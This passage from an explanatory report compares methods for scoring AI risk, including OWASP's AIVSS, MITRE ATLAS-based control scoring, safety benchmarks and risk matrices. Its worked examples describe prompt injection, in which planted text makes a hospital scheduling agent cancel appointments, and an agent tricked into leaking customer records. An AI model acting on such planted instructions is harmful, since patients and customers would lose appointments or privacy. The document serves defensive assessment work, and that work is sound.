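Suppose both of the hospital attacker's objectives take little skill and face no effective control. Both likelihoods are high, and with high impact the risk is 9. If a receptionist must confirm every cancellation, the second objective has a low chance of success. Its capability fit is still high, so the lookup table gives it a moderate likelihood. The scenario's likelihood falls to moderate and its risk to 6. The drop from 9 to 6 doesn't mean the risk fell by a third, because the numbers come from multiplying ordinal grades.

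Van hamme and colleagues demonstrated the method on OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent. They modelled a developer who uses it to help run an online booking platform, and identified nine impact scenarios. Eight had high impact, so impact barely distinguished them. In one scenario, a malicious customer gets the agent to leak other customers' records. Its risk score was 9, and stayed there after the developer isolated the agent's command-line tool from the network, because the agent could still send data out in other ways. Restricting who could receive the agent's emails and filtering its replies lowered the score to 3.

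The agent was as easy to manipulate when the rating was 3 as when it was 9. The rating fell because manipulation was no longer enough to get the data out. The first control closed a real route, but the rating stayed at 9 because it depends on the easiest route left. For this reason, Van hamme and colleagues advise looking at all the feasible routes as well as the easiest.

Counting only the easiest route can also understate the risk. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the method would give the objective the same grade as a single 30% route. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact.

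The choice of impact grade can also change the risk level. In another scenario, the agent misunderstands an ordinary request and corrupts booking records, with no attacker involved. Moderate likelihood and high impact gave this scenario a risk of 6, which is "high". The impact table rates accidental corruption of the database as only moderate, but the method uses the highest impact across all threat sources, including attackers. With the grade for accidents, the risk would be 4, which is "moderate".

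All of these ratings depend on expert judgement. The coarse grades avoid false precision. Assessors record a rating at each point of the tree so that others can challenge it. Van hamme and colleagues suggest using data from attack tests or operating logs to improve the likelihoods.

### Grades derived from evidence

Huang and colleagues leave less to the assessors' judgement. Their framework uses MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and ways to mitigate them. Assessors score individual security controls from 0 to 3 against a written rubric. For limits on how many requests a user can make, for example, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer, and 3 a limit that adapts to conditions.

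The rules first convert control scores into a strength for each mitigation. Some controls are mandatory, and others can compensate for one another. A mitigation's strength is the lower of its weakest mandatory control's score and its strongest compensating control's score. For example, if the mandatory controls score 2 and 3 and the compensating ones score 0 and 1, the strength is 1.

Each attack technique has core mitigations, which block it directly, and may have optional ones, such as monitoring. Their strengths determine how feasible the technique is:

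| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | At least one core mitigation is at 0 |
| 2 | No core mitigation is at 0, but a core one is at 1 or an optional one is at 0 |
| 1 | All core mitigations are at 2 or 3, no optional one is at 0, and a core one is at 2 or an optional one is at 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | All core mitigations are at 3 and all optional ones are at 2 or 3 |

Suppose the hospital's core mitigations against planted instructions are message filtering, which scores 3, and human approval, which scores 0. Feasibility is 3 despite the excellent filter. If the hospital raises human approval to 3 and has one optional mitigation, monitoring, which scores 1, feasibility falls to 1.

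The framework assumes that an attacker already has the necessary access and can keep trying, so these levels are not probabilities. The system's owner supplies or confirms a separate grade for impact, from 0 (negligible) to 3 (severe).

Huang and colleagues used an automated solver to run 302 checks for faults in the rules, such as a set of scores that leads to no level or a stronger control that raises feasibility. They found none. The rules are therefore consistent, but the checks can't show whether attackers find level 3 techniques easier than level 1 techniques.

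### The test on five projects

Huang and colleagues applied the framework to five open-source AI projects. They used 54 techniques and the 15 of 62 controls they could check in public code repositories. They scored a control as 0 if they found no evidence of it, which may overstate feasibility. Because they couldn't know how people use each project, they set every impact score to 2.

To calculate an index for each project, they multiplied feasibility by impact for each technique and added the results. The maximum is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324. They then recalculated the index as if each project had eight of the controls at full strength, leaving out one that did not apply to Ultralytics.

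| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at level 3, before | Techniques at level 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 |
| Cassava example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 |

KServe, a platform for running AI models, improved by 14 points because seven techniques moved from level 1 to level 0. Its 19 most feasible techniques stayed at the same level. The worst single result, 3 × 2 = 6, also stayed the same in every project, because each still lacked a core mitigation for at least one technique. The improved total may not matter to an attacker who needs only one workable technique. Huang and colleagues treat the index as a rough summary and rely more on the number of techniques at each level.

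They also made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic security scan. One technique in each project moved from level 1 to level 0. The framework's levels therefore change in response to engineering work, though these two controls made little difference.

The results depend on how the rules combine controls. Under a stricter version, in which any weak control limits the whole mitigation, all five projects scored 324 both before and after the improvements. The stricter rules were just as consistent, but their results no longer distinguished a well-defended project from a poorly defended one.

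The control scores also depend on human judgement. Two assessors independently scored the same 15 controls for both KServe and vLLM, giving 30 pairs of ratings. They agreed exactly on 60.0% of the pairs (7 of 15 for KServe and 11 of 15 for vLLM) and to within one level on 96.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41. With partial credit for near misses, it was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on the weighting.

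Huang and colleagues expect these differences to affect feasibility only locally, since nearly all are of a single level. But in 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor scored a control at 0 and the other did not. If that control determines the strength of a core mitigation, whether the technique gets the highest feasibility level depends on which score is used. Many disagreements arose where documents described a practice but no file proved that anyone enforced it. If the evidence was still unclear after discussion, the assessors kept the lower score.

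### What the order leaves out

Suppose the hospital's top three threats have expected yearly costs of $100,000, $95,000 and $5,000. The first two deserve almost equal attention, but the ranking shows only their order. A clinic with expected costs of $100, $2 and $1 could have the same ranking. If every cost at the hospital doubled, the ranking would stay the same, so a manager who saw only the ranking would have no reason to increase the budget.

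Grades can show a change in absolute risk, but only when the risk crosses a boundary between grades. If "moderate" covers yearly probabilities from 10% to 50%, a threat that goes from 20% to 40% keeps its grade. Grades also don't order threats that share a grade. For example, KServe's 19 techniques at level 3, all with the same assumed impact, are tied for first place.

The top threat on a general list may not be the top threat for a particular hospital. Prompt injection is a sensible first choice for a hospital whose scheduling agent reads strangers' messages and can change the calendar. A hospital that uses an LLM only to draft letters from its own records, with no access to other software, could reasonably put misinformation first, although OWASP ranks it seventh. That hospital can still use OWASP's list as a reminder of what to consider, but it has to judge the order for itself.

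### Why separate rankings cannot be merged

OWASP's second ranked list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first appeared in December 2025. Its categories include goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. OWASP intends organizations to use both.

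Third place on a list means only that two entries on that list rank higher, so the most important threat on one list could matter less than the tenth on the other. If a hospital combined the lists into a top twenty by placing the two first entries at the top, then the two second entries, and so on, it could rank a less important threat above a more important one.

The categories also overlap. If a patient's message tricks the agent into cancelling appointments, the hospital could file the incident under prompt injection or excessive agency on the LLM list, and under goal hijacking or tool misuse on the agentic list. A merged list would count the same danger several times. How a list divides threats also affects their order. If prompt injection were split into two entries, one for text and one for images, each would have fewer incidents and might rank lower, although the danger would be the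 same.

A threat that appears in two rankings makes them only slightly easier to compare. Suppose two panels rank threats to the same system by the same standard, and both put data leaks third. Any threat above data leaks on one list then outranks any threat below them on the other. But the rankings don't show whether the two threats above data leaks on the first list are more or less important than the two above them on the second.

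## What does a quantitative score say about an AI system?

The hospital may know from a ranking that prompt injection deserves attention first, but it still has to decide what to do about the flaw that the testing firm scored at 7.1 out of 10. A score like this can come from either of two procedures. Assessors can rate the features of a flaw or a system and combine the ratings with a formula, which doesn't require them to observe the system in operation. Alternatively, testers can run the system many times and count the outcomes.

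### CVSS: the severity of a software flaw

Security teams usually score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. In version 4.0, an assessor answers eleven questions about a flaw. Five concern the attack: how close the attacker must get to the system, how complex the attack is, whether it needs special conditions, what access rights the attacker must already have, and whether another person has to take part. The other six concern damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, in the flawed system and in other systems. A calculator turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

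OWASP's scoring guide for AI agents contains ten worked examples. In one, an outsider without an account sends instructions over the internet to an agent that can run code, and takes full control of the agent and the systems behind it. This flaw scores 9.4. In another, agents act without leaving proper logs, which scores 5.3 because any ordinary user can trigger the flaw but it causes only a minor loss of integrity. Quite different attacks can share a score. Another flaw also scores 9.4 and does equally complete damage, but only someone with an account on the internal network can exploit it.

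A CVSS base score measures damage only in technical terms. A few altered calendar entries count as a low loss of integrity, whether the appointments are for routine check-ups or chemotherapy.

### AIVSS: what an agent adds

The designers of OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, argue that the same flaw is worse in an agent than in passive software. Their example is a flaw that exposes a database. It is dangerous in a reporting tool, but catastrophic in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor without anyone's approval. AIVSS therefore starts with the CVSS score and adds an amount for what the agent can do. Ken Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026, and it appears to be the latest. It uses two formulas:

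AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS (Agentic AI Risk Score) is the amount added to the flaw's own CVSS score to account for the agent's capabilities. The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the flaw's score and the maximum, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap AARS covers.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because attacks on agents often consist of ordinary language and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

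The mitigation factor is 1.00 if defenses are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong. Defenses are strong if someone has validated them and they hold up under real conditions. The default is 1.00, so an assessor has to justify any reduction.

The factor sum adds up ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1.0. The hospital's testing firm might rate the scheduling agent like this:

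| Factor | What a rating of 1.0 means | Hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful access to other software | 0.5 (it can change only the calendar) |
| Language | Ordinary-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1.0 |
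| Non-determinism | The same input can lead to very different actions | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1.0 |
| Persistence | Its memory lasts from one session to the next | 0.5 (it remembers only the current session) |
| Identity | It can take on other roles or permissions while running | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | It takes part in complex coordination among agents | 0.5 (it works with one reminder agent) |
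| Self-modification | It can alter its own tools or write and run code | 0.0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **6.5** |

### How the hospital's flaw gets 7.1

One of OWASP's examples resembles the hospital's flaw. An attacker uses prompt injection to shift an assistant's goal little by little, and the assistant gives inaccurate results without setting off any alarm. The attack is complex and the damage to confidentiality and integrity is low, so CVSS gives it 2.1. Suppose the testing firm gives the same CVSS answers for the hidden text that triggers cancellations, and uses the default multiplier of 0.97:

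- The room above the CVSS score is 10 − 2.1 = 7.9.
- The amount added is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
- Without effective mitigation, the total is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1, or "high".
- With strong mitigation, it is 7.08 × 0.67 = 4.74, which rounds to 4.7, or "medium".

About 70% of the 7.1 comes from the ratings of the agent and 30% from the flaw. If the flaw were merely theoretical, the multiplier of 0.50 would also produce 4.7, even with no mitigation. A manager who sees only "4.7, medium" can't tell whether the hospital has good defenses or nobody has worked out the attack yet.

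Changing a single rating can move the score into a different category. If another assessor gave the agent 0.5 for opacity because its logs are incomplete but still useful, the factor sum would be 6.0 and the score 6.7, which is "medium".

Without mitigation, the formula is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. For the hospital's agent, the weight on 10 is 0.65 × 0.97, or about 0.63, and the weight on CVSS is about 0.37, so the score is roughly 6.3 + 0.37 × CVSS. Even a trivial flaw in this agent therefore scores at least 6.3. Any flaw with a CVSS score from 1.8 to 7.1 is rated "high", and anything above that is rated "critical".

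OWASP's ten examples show the same compression. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three rated critical, three high, three medium and one low. Their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical and three high. The AIVSS severity bands would be little help to a security team deciding which of the seven critical examples to fix first.

When the amount added is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP advises restricting the agent rather than focusing on the individual flaw. This is sensible for prompt injection, because an attacker can try another wording if one is blocked. But the score is a poor measure of how well a restriction works. If a receptionist had to confirm every cancellation, the attacker could no longer cancel anything without a human's consent, yet the autonomy rating would fall from 1.0 to 0 and the score only from 7.1 to 6.3. The assessor might also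 count the receptionist as a strong mitigation, which would bring the score down to 4.2, but counting the same control twice is questionable.

### Judgements and provisional constants

Everything an assessor enters into AIVSS is a judgement, including the eleven answers behind the CVSS score. The guide's examples show how much latitude this leaves. A CVSS assessor must decide whether a person other than the attacker has to take part in an attack. In the goal-shifting example, OWASP's assessors answered yes because the attacker must converse with the assistant. An assessor who followed the CVSS definition more strictly would answer no and get a higher base score.

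The ten factors raise similar problems. The rubric describes autonomy as acting without human approval, but the same example gets only 0.5 for autonomy because the attacker has to keep the conversation going. In some examples, a factor gets 0 because it is irrelevant to the scenario, but the general definition of 0 is that the agent lacks the characteristic. The testing firm could reasonably follow either reading, so two competent assessors may calculate different factor sums for the same agent.

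The designers chose the constants. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional anchor, settled by consensus, and plans to calibrate it as organizations report how well their mitigations work. There is a lower limit because no mitigation can anticipate everything an agent might do, which justifies a limit above zero but not 0.67 in particular. The guide also gives reasons for setting 0.97 close to 1.00, but no data to support choosing it over 0.90.

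Strong mitigation caps every score at 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so no flaw behind strong defenses can be "high", even one that attackers are exploiting. For the hospital's agent, with its factor sum of 6.5 and the default multiplier, strong mitigation puts every possible flaw between 4.2 and 6.7, which is "medium" whatever the CVSS score. The guide describes the CVSS score as a floor for the risk, but the mitigation factor multiplies the whole total, so the flaw that starts at 9.4 would end at 6.6.

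### The warnings that come with AIVSS

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, not interval, data. Users should therefore not average them, and should treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent. They should also not compare AIVSS scores directly with CVSS base scores.

The first warning is correct but doesn't go far enough. The factor sum divided by ten is an average of ten graded ratings, so the formula already contains the operation users are told to avoid. It also treats "partial" as exactly half of "full" and half a point of autonomy as equal to half a point of opacity, though nobody has shown that either equality holds.

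These choices can reverse the order of two scores. The hospital's agent has five full ratings and three partial ones. Suppose a clinic's agent has the same flaw, but six full ratings and no partial ones. The hospital's agent scores 7.1 and the clinic's 6.7. If "partial" counted as 0.3 instead of 0.5, the grades would still be in the same order, but the hospital's agent would score 6.6, below the clinic's unchanged 6.7. AIVSS scores therefore rank systems dependably only if 0.5 is the right value for "partial".

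Grouping scores into bands reduces false precision within each band but concentrates it at the boundaries. OWASP treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful, though that gap is about one half-point rating on this scale.

The warning about CVSS is easy to overlook because AIVSS uses the same score bands and band names. Suppose the hospital has a CVSS rule that requires technicians to repair every flaw scored 7.0 or higher within a week. If someone applies that rule to AIVSS scores, nearly every flaw in the scheduling agent becomes urgent, so the hospital would need a separate rule for AIVSS.

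An AIVSS score also describes a single scenario rather than a whole category of threat. The guide lists its ten core risks from most to least severe, in experts' judgment, with tool misuse first and the exploitation of agent orchestration fourth, but orchestration gets the highest score in the worked examples, 10.0. The ranking and the scores are consistent because a different tool misuse scenario could have scored higher or lower.

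AIVSS is still useful as a structured list of questions. The hospital's 7.1 is hard to interpret by itself, but the ratings behind it show that the agent acts without approval, takes instructions in ordinary language and leaves no record of its reasons. The hospital can change each of these. OWASP is also working on a companion method that uses decision trees to recommend an action based on the circumstances of a flaw.

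### Scores from tests: the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Testing replaces some of these judgements with counts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record from a company that tests AI models, reports the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. For two models released in November 2026, the results were 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates have a true zero, so we can say that attacks succeeded about four times as often against Gemini 4 Neon. AIVSS scores of 7.1 and 3.5 can't be compared in this way.

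Combining several tests into one number reintroduces judgement. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduces the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which scores how well AI models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The Future of Life Institute's similarly named AI Safety Index grades companies rather than models.

It has five components: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The first four are public evaluations. The firm developed the fifth to test whether a model still refuses when prompts use common adversarial techniques, such as wording meant to trick it into complying.

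The first component takes its name from FORTRESS, a public test. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes 500 adversarial prompts that experts wrote about threats to national security and public safety. Each prompt has its own rubric of four to seven yes/no questions for judging the answer. According to Scale Labs, every harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, and a panel of language models judges the answers. Without the counterparts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

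Artificial Analysis deals with the same problem by combining the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Its index is a weighted mean of the two, with more weight on refusals because the harms it covers are so serious.

The weights in a combined score can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose a score gives 70% weight to refusing harmful requests and 30% to answering harmless ones. Model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 80% and answers 95%. Both score 84.5. With weights of 80 and 20, A would lead by 88 to 83, and with weights of 60 and 40, B would lead by 86 to 81. A hospital that wants a model to answer patients' questions about overdoses might prefer B, while a company with anonymous users might prefer A, so both need to see the separate rates.

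Whether a higher safety score is better depends on the measure. Higher is better on the Artificial Analysis index, but the dashboard in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests on which lower is safer.

The Artificial Analysis scores also describe different kinds of systems. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, which may include filters around the model. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. This suits the firm's purpose of simulating what a motivated person could do with each model. But a hospital that runs an open-weight model behind a good filter is using a different system from the one the firm scored.

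### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate measures how often a particular version of a model refused a particular set of requests under the test conditions. If a model refuses 475 of 500 prompts, the rate is 95%. If the prompts were a random sample of all the harmful requests people might send, the usual margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. But experts choose the prompts for their difficulty or importance, and real attackers change their approach when one fails. The margin therefore accounts only for chance variation among similar prompts and leaves out differences between the test and real use.

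A model's refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests it receives. Suppose two organizations use a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests, and one gets 100 such requests a year while the other gets a million. If those requests resemble the test, the model will comply about once a year at the first organization and about 10,000 times at the second. Repeated attempts also raise a user's chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

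A simple refusal rate also leaves out the size of the harm, because it gives every prompt the same weight, whether it concerns a minor hack or a nerve agent. Some answers may not lead to harm because they are wrong, freely available elsewhere, or useless to someone without a laboratory. To estimate how likely a harm is, assessors need evidence about these factors as well as the test result.

For the hospital, the index's largest gap is in the harms it covers. Artificial Analysis deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, including offensive hacking, self-harm, child abuse, and chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. It plans to add malicious tool calls, in which a model misuses the software it controls, in a future version. Until then, a model could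 have the top score and still cancel a cancer patient's appointment when hidden text instructs it to.

The hospital could run a more relevant test itself by sending 200 messages with planted instructions to a copy of the agent. If 14 led to a cancellation, the rate would be 7%. That rate would apply only to those messages and that version of the agent, but unlike the 7.1, it would be based on the agent's observed behavior.

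### How a benchmark can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed test that people use to compare models. *BenchRisk*, a method for rating benchmarks, comes from McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. They examined the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and identified 57 ways in which a benchmark could give users faulty information for a real decision, along with 196 measures that would help. They sorted the problems into five groups, all of which can affect a refusal rate:

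- **Comprehensiveness:** the test leaves out something that matters to the user, such as tool calls.
- **Intelligibility:** users misunderstand the result, for example by reading "safety index" as a measure of safety in general.
- **Consistency:** the result changes when testers repeat the test, because models can answer the same prompt differently.
- **Correctness:** the scoring is wrong, as when a judging model mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal.
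- **Longevity:** the test becomes less informative over time, often because developers have trained their models on its prompts.

The last problem is a particular concern for an index built largely from public tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and FORTRESS has both public and private prompts. However, McGregor and colleagues point out that researchers learn more from a benchmark they can download, so keeping items private can make a benchmark more reliable for buyers but less useful to science.

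BenchRisk gives a benchmark points for reducing these risks. Each problem has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and the risk is their product. For example, a developer that can run a test without limit can keep adjusting its model until the score improves. McGregor and colleagues give this problem a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts testing on demand, which they estimate reduces the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns no points for this problem.

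Benchmarks can reduce the same risk in different ways. One such risk is that developers build a benchmark's correct answers or its judging program into the system under test. AILuminate keeps its evaluator private and receives 0.7 points. WinoGrande receives 0.8 because it checks answers against a list, and nobody has a legitimate reason to build that list into a product.

All 26 benchmarks had significant risks in at least one of the five groups. But BenchRisk scores are themselves computed from experts' estimates of every severity and every reduction. When five of the researchers independently scored BBQ, a test of social bias, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.53. BenchRisk is better suited to finding a benchmark's specific weaknesses than to showing that one benchmark is twice as reliable as another.

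## What happens when grades are treated as numbers?

Many of the numbers in AI risk assessments start out as grades. An assessor decides that a practice deserves level 3 or that a threat is "moderate", and writes down a numeral for convenience. Later someone averages, multiplies or adds the numerals, and the result looks like a measurement. OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, but many audits and scoring tools do similar arithmetic without a warning.

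### Averages depend on the numerals

Suppose an auditor grades two organizations on two practices, using four levels. Organization A is at level 3 in both. Organization B is at level 1 in one and level 4 in the other. Numbering the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives A an average of 3.0 and B an average of 2.5, so A leads. Numbering them 1, 2, 3 and 10 keeps the levels in the same order and leaves A's average at 3.0, but it raises B's average to 5.5, so B leads.

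Uneven numberings, like the one that jumps to 10, are a normal option. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several ways to number five grades, including 1 to 5, 0 to 4, −2 to 2, and the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. If the auditor uses the first four numbers of the doubling series, A averages 4.0 and B averages 4.5, so B leads again. An auditor who chooses between even steps and doubling is making a claim about how much better level 4 is than level 3. The auditor could support that claim with evidence, but the levels alone don't provide any.

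Some comparisons of averages hold however the levels are numbered, as long as the numbers keep the levels in order. If organization C is at levels 2 and 3 and organization D is at levels 3 and 4, D always has the higher average. An auditor can check for this by sorting each organization's grades from lowest to highest and comparing them position by position. If one organization is never behind and is ahead at least once, its average is higher under every such numbering. A and B fail this check because A has the better low grade and B has the better high grade. In that case, the auditor can report both sets of grades and leave out the average.

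### How a risk matrix reverses two risks

A risk matrix adds a further problem. Assessors often start with real quantities, sort them into bins, and multiply the bin numbers. Suppose the hospital divides probability into five bins, each 0.2 wide, and loss into five bins, each $20,000 wide:

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Bins | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cancellations | 0.21 | $21,000 | 2 and 2 | 4 | $4,410 |
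| Leaked records | 0.19 | $59,000 | 1 and 3 | 3 | $11,210 |

The matrix ranks wrong cancellations first, although leaked records have more than twice the expected loss. This happens because the cancellations are just above the bottom of both their bins, while the leak is just below the top of both its bins.

Published matrices can also rate a smaller loss as a higher risk than a larger one. Krisper repeats an example based on a US military standard. A machine that spills one ounce of fuel five times an hour loses 52.5 pounds a week, and the standard's matrix rates this as a medium risk. A machine that leaks ten pounds once a week gets a high rating.

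The example comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who analyzed such grids mathematically. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for instance less than 10%. They can give the same grade to very different risks, and a higher grade to the smaller of two risks. Cox also concluded that the grades can't be used to divide money efficiently between countermeasures.

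A well-designed matrix does get some comparisons right. Cox proposed three conditions, which Krisper summarizes. Every risk in the top grade should be larger than every risk in the bottom grade. A small change in the inputs should not move a risk straight from the bottom grade to the top. Risks with the same grade should be about the same size. For a four-by-four grid with equal bins and three grades, only one arrangement qualifies. A risk is low if either input is in the lowest quarter, high if both are in the upper half, and medium otherwise. If losses go up to $100,000, the grades cover these expected losses:

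- Low: $0 to $25,000
- Medium: $6,250 to $50,000
- High: $25,000 to $100,000

A manager can therefore trust that a high risk is larger than a low one. But a medium risk may be smaller than a low one or larger than a high one. If the hospital's risks were spread evenly across this grid, only 22% of random pairs would pair a low risk with a high one.

Matrices do worst when likely harms are small and unlikely harms are large, a pattern that the blog Eight to Late (2009) describes as quite common. Cox showed that a matrix can then be worse than a random choice. A two-by-two grid is enough to see why. Suppose the hospital splits it at 50% and $50,000, and grades a risk as low if both inputs are in the lower half and medium if one is in the upper half:

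| Risk | Probability | Loss | Grade | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking errors | 60% | $15,000 | Medium | $9,000 |
| Malicious cancellations | 40% | $35,000 | Low | $14,000 |
| Leaked records | 15% | $60,000 | Medium | $9,000 |

The largest expected loss gets the lowest grade. A manager who used the grid to choose between malicious cancellations and either of the other risks would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

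### Faults at each step

Krisper lists 24 problems across the five steps of an assessment: choosing the factors, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the results and making a decision. Many begin with the rating, where an assessor has to pick one bin for each factor. If the assessor thinks a probability is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, picking one bin hides that uncertainty. Precision is also lost when the assessor knows the probability is between 0.21 and 0.22 but can report only the whole bin.

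Unclear boundaries between grades make this worse. The car safety standard ISO 26262 has one exposure level for situations that most drivers meet a few times a year and another for those that an average driver meets at least once a month. Assessors could disagree about which level applies to a situation that arises six times a year. The choice matters because moving a borderline case from the strictest class of requirements to the second strictest can halve the development effort, according to Krisper.

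The rule for combining ratings is often arbitrary too. If the lowest level is numbered 0, multiplying by it makes the whole score 0, however severe the other factors are. Adding and multiplying can also rank the same risks differently. Krisper regards both as invalid for ordinal levels, but addition is defensible if every level of likelihood and loss covers a tenfold range. Moving up one level on either scale then adds 1 to the sum and multiplies the expected loss by about ten. If two risks have sums at least 2 apart, the larger sum always means a larger expected loss, but if the sums differ by only 1, the order may be wrong. Multiplication fails on these scales because levels 1 and 5 give 5 while levels 3 and 3 give 9, even though both pairs cover the same range of expected losses.

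### Turning words into numbers

A table that matches words with numbers seems to solve the problem, because everyone can look up what "high" means. One widely used set of tables is in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which covers information security. It uses the same numbers for likelihood, impact and overall risk. For errors, accidents and acts of nature it also gives frequencies:

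| Grade | Range | Single number | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | 10 | More than 100 times a year |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | 10 to 100 times a year |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | 1 to 10 times a year |
| Low | 5–20 | 2 | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years |
| Very low | 0–4 | 0 | Less than once in 10 years |

The ranges look like percentages, but a footnote defines the guide's "likelihood" as a score that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement. A reader who missed the footnote would take "moderate" to mean a probability between 21% and 79%.

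The single numbers are no better suited to arithmetic. An accident that happens 30 times a year gets an 8 and one that happens three times a year gets a 5, so a tenfold difference in frequency becomes a ratio of 1.6. A catastrophic accident expected once in 12 years gets a 0 for likelihood, so if a user multiplied that by an impact of 10, the risk score would be 0. NIST avoids this by using lookup tables to combine grades, and says that the meanings of such numbers don't carry over to other contexts.

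The lookup tables can also mislead. One combines the likelihood that an attack happens with the likelihood that it causes harm. A "moderate" chance of an attack and a "very high" chance of harm produce a "high" overall likelihood. FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* objects that a loss from an attack can't be more likely than the attack. Seven of the table's 25 cells have this fault. The institute promotes a rival quantitative method, but its objection is correct if the grades stand for probabilities. NIST can reply that the grades are only scores, but then readers can't use the table to estimate how likely a loss is.

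### How people read "very likely"

Even a precise definition doesn't help if readers ignore it. The best evidence comes from climate science, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, attaches a probability to each of seven phrases. Among the phrases Verma, Howgego and Padma list, "likely" means more than 66%, "very likely" more than 90%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%.

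In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public understands these phrases. More than 10,000 people in 24 countries read sentences containing the phrases and estimated the probabilities they meant. Some people saw only the words, and others also saw numerical ranges. Interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning 27% of the time with words alone and 40% with numbers added, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. People tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, Fordham University reports. Adding numbers helped most with the most extreme phrases, where it doubled the share of correct interpretations.

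People also disagree about what a term means. Juanchich (2020) notes that some take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) criticize the IPCC's preference for negative terms such as "unlikely" over positive ones such as "a small probability".

These participants were members of the public reading about a politically charged subject, and a trained security team with an agreed table would probably do better. But risk reports also go to people who have never seen the table. Suppose the hospital's specialists write that an attack is "very likely", meaning more than 90%, and a board member enters 70% in a budget model. Even if the specialists' estimate was sound, the figure in the model is more than 20 percentage points too low. The specialists could have prevented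 the error by writing the percentage next to the words, though the experiment suggests that many readers would still get it wrong.

### Turning numbers into words

Converting numbers to grades discards information even if everyone agrees on the grades. For example, NIST's guide suggests bins that include 36–70 and 71–85. It describes the difference between scores of 70 and 71 as relatively insignificant and the difference between 36 and 70 as relatively significant, yet its bins give 70 and 71 different grades and 36 and 70 the same one.

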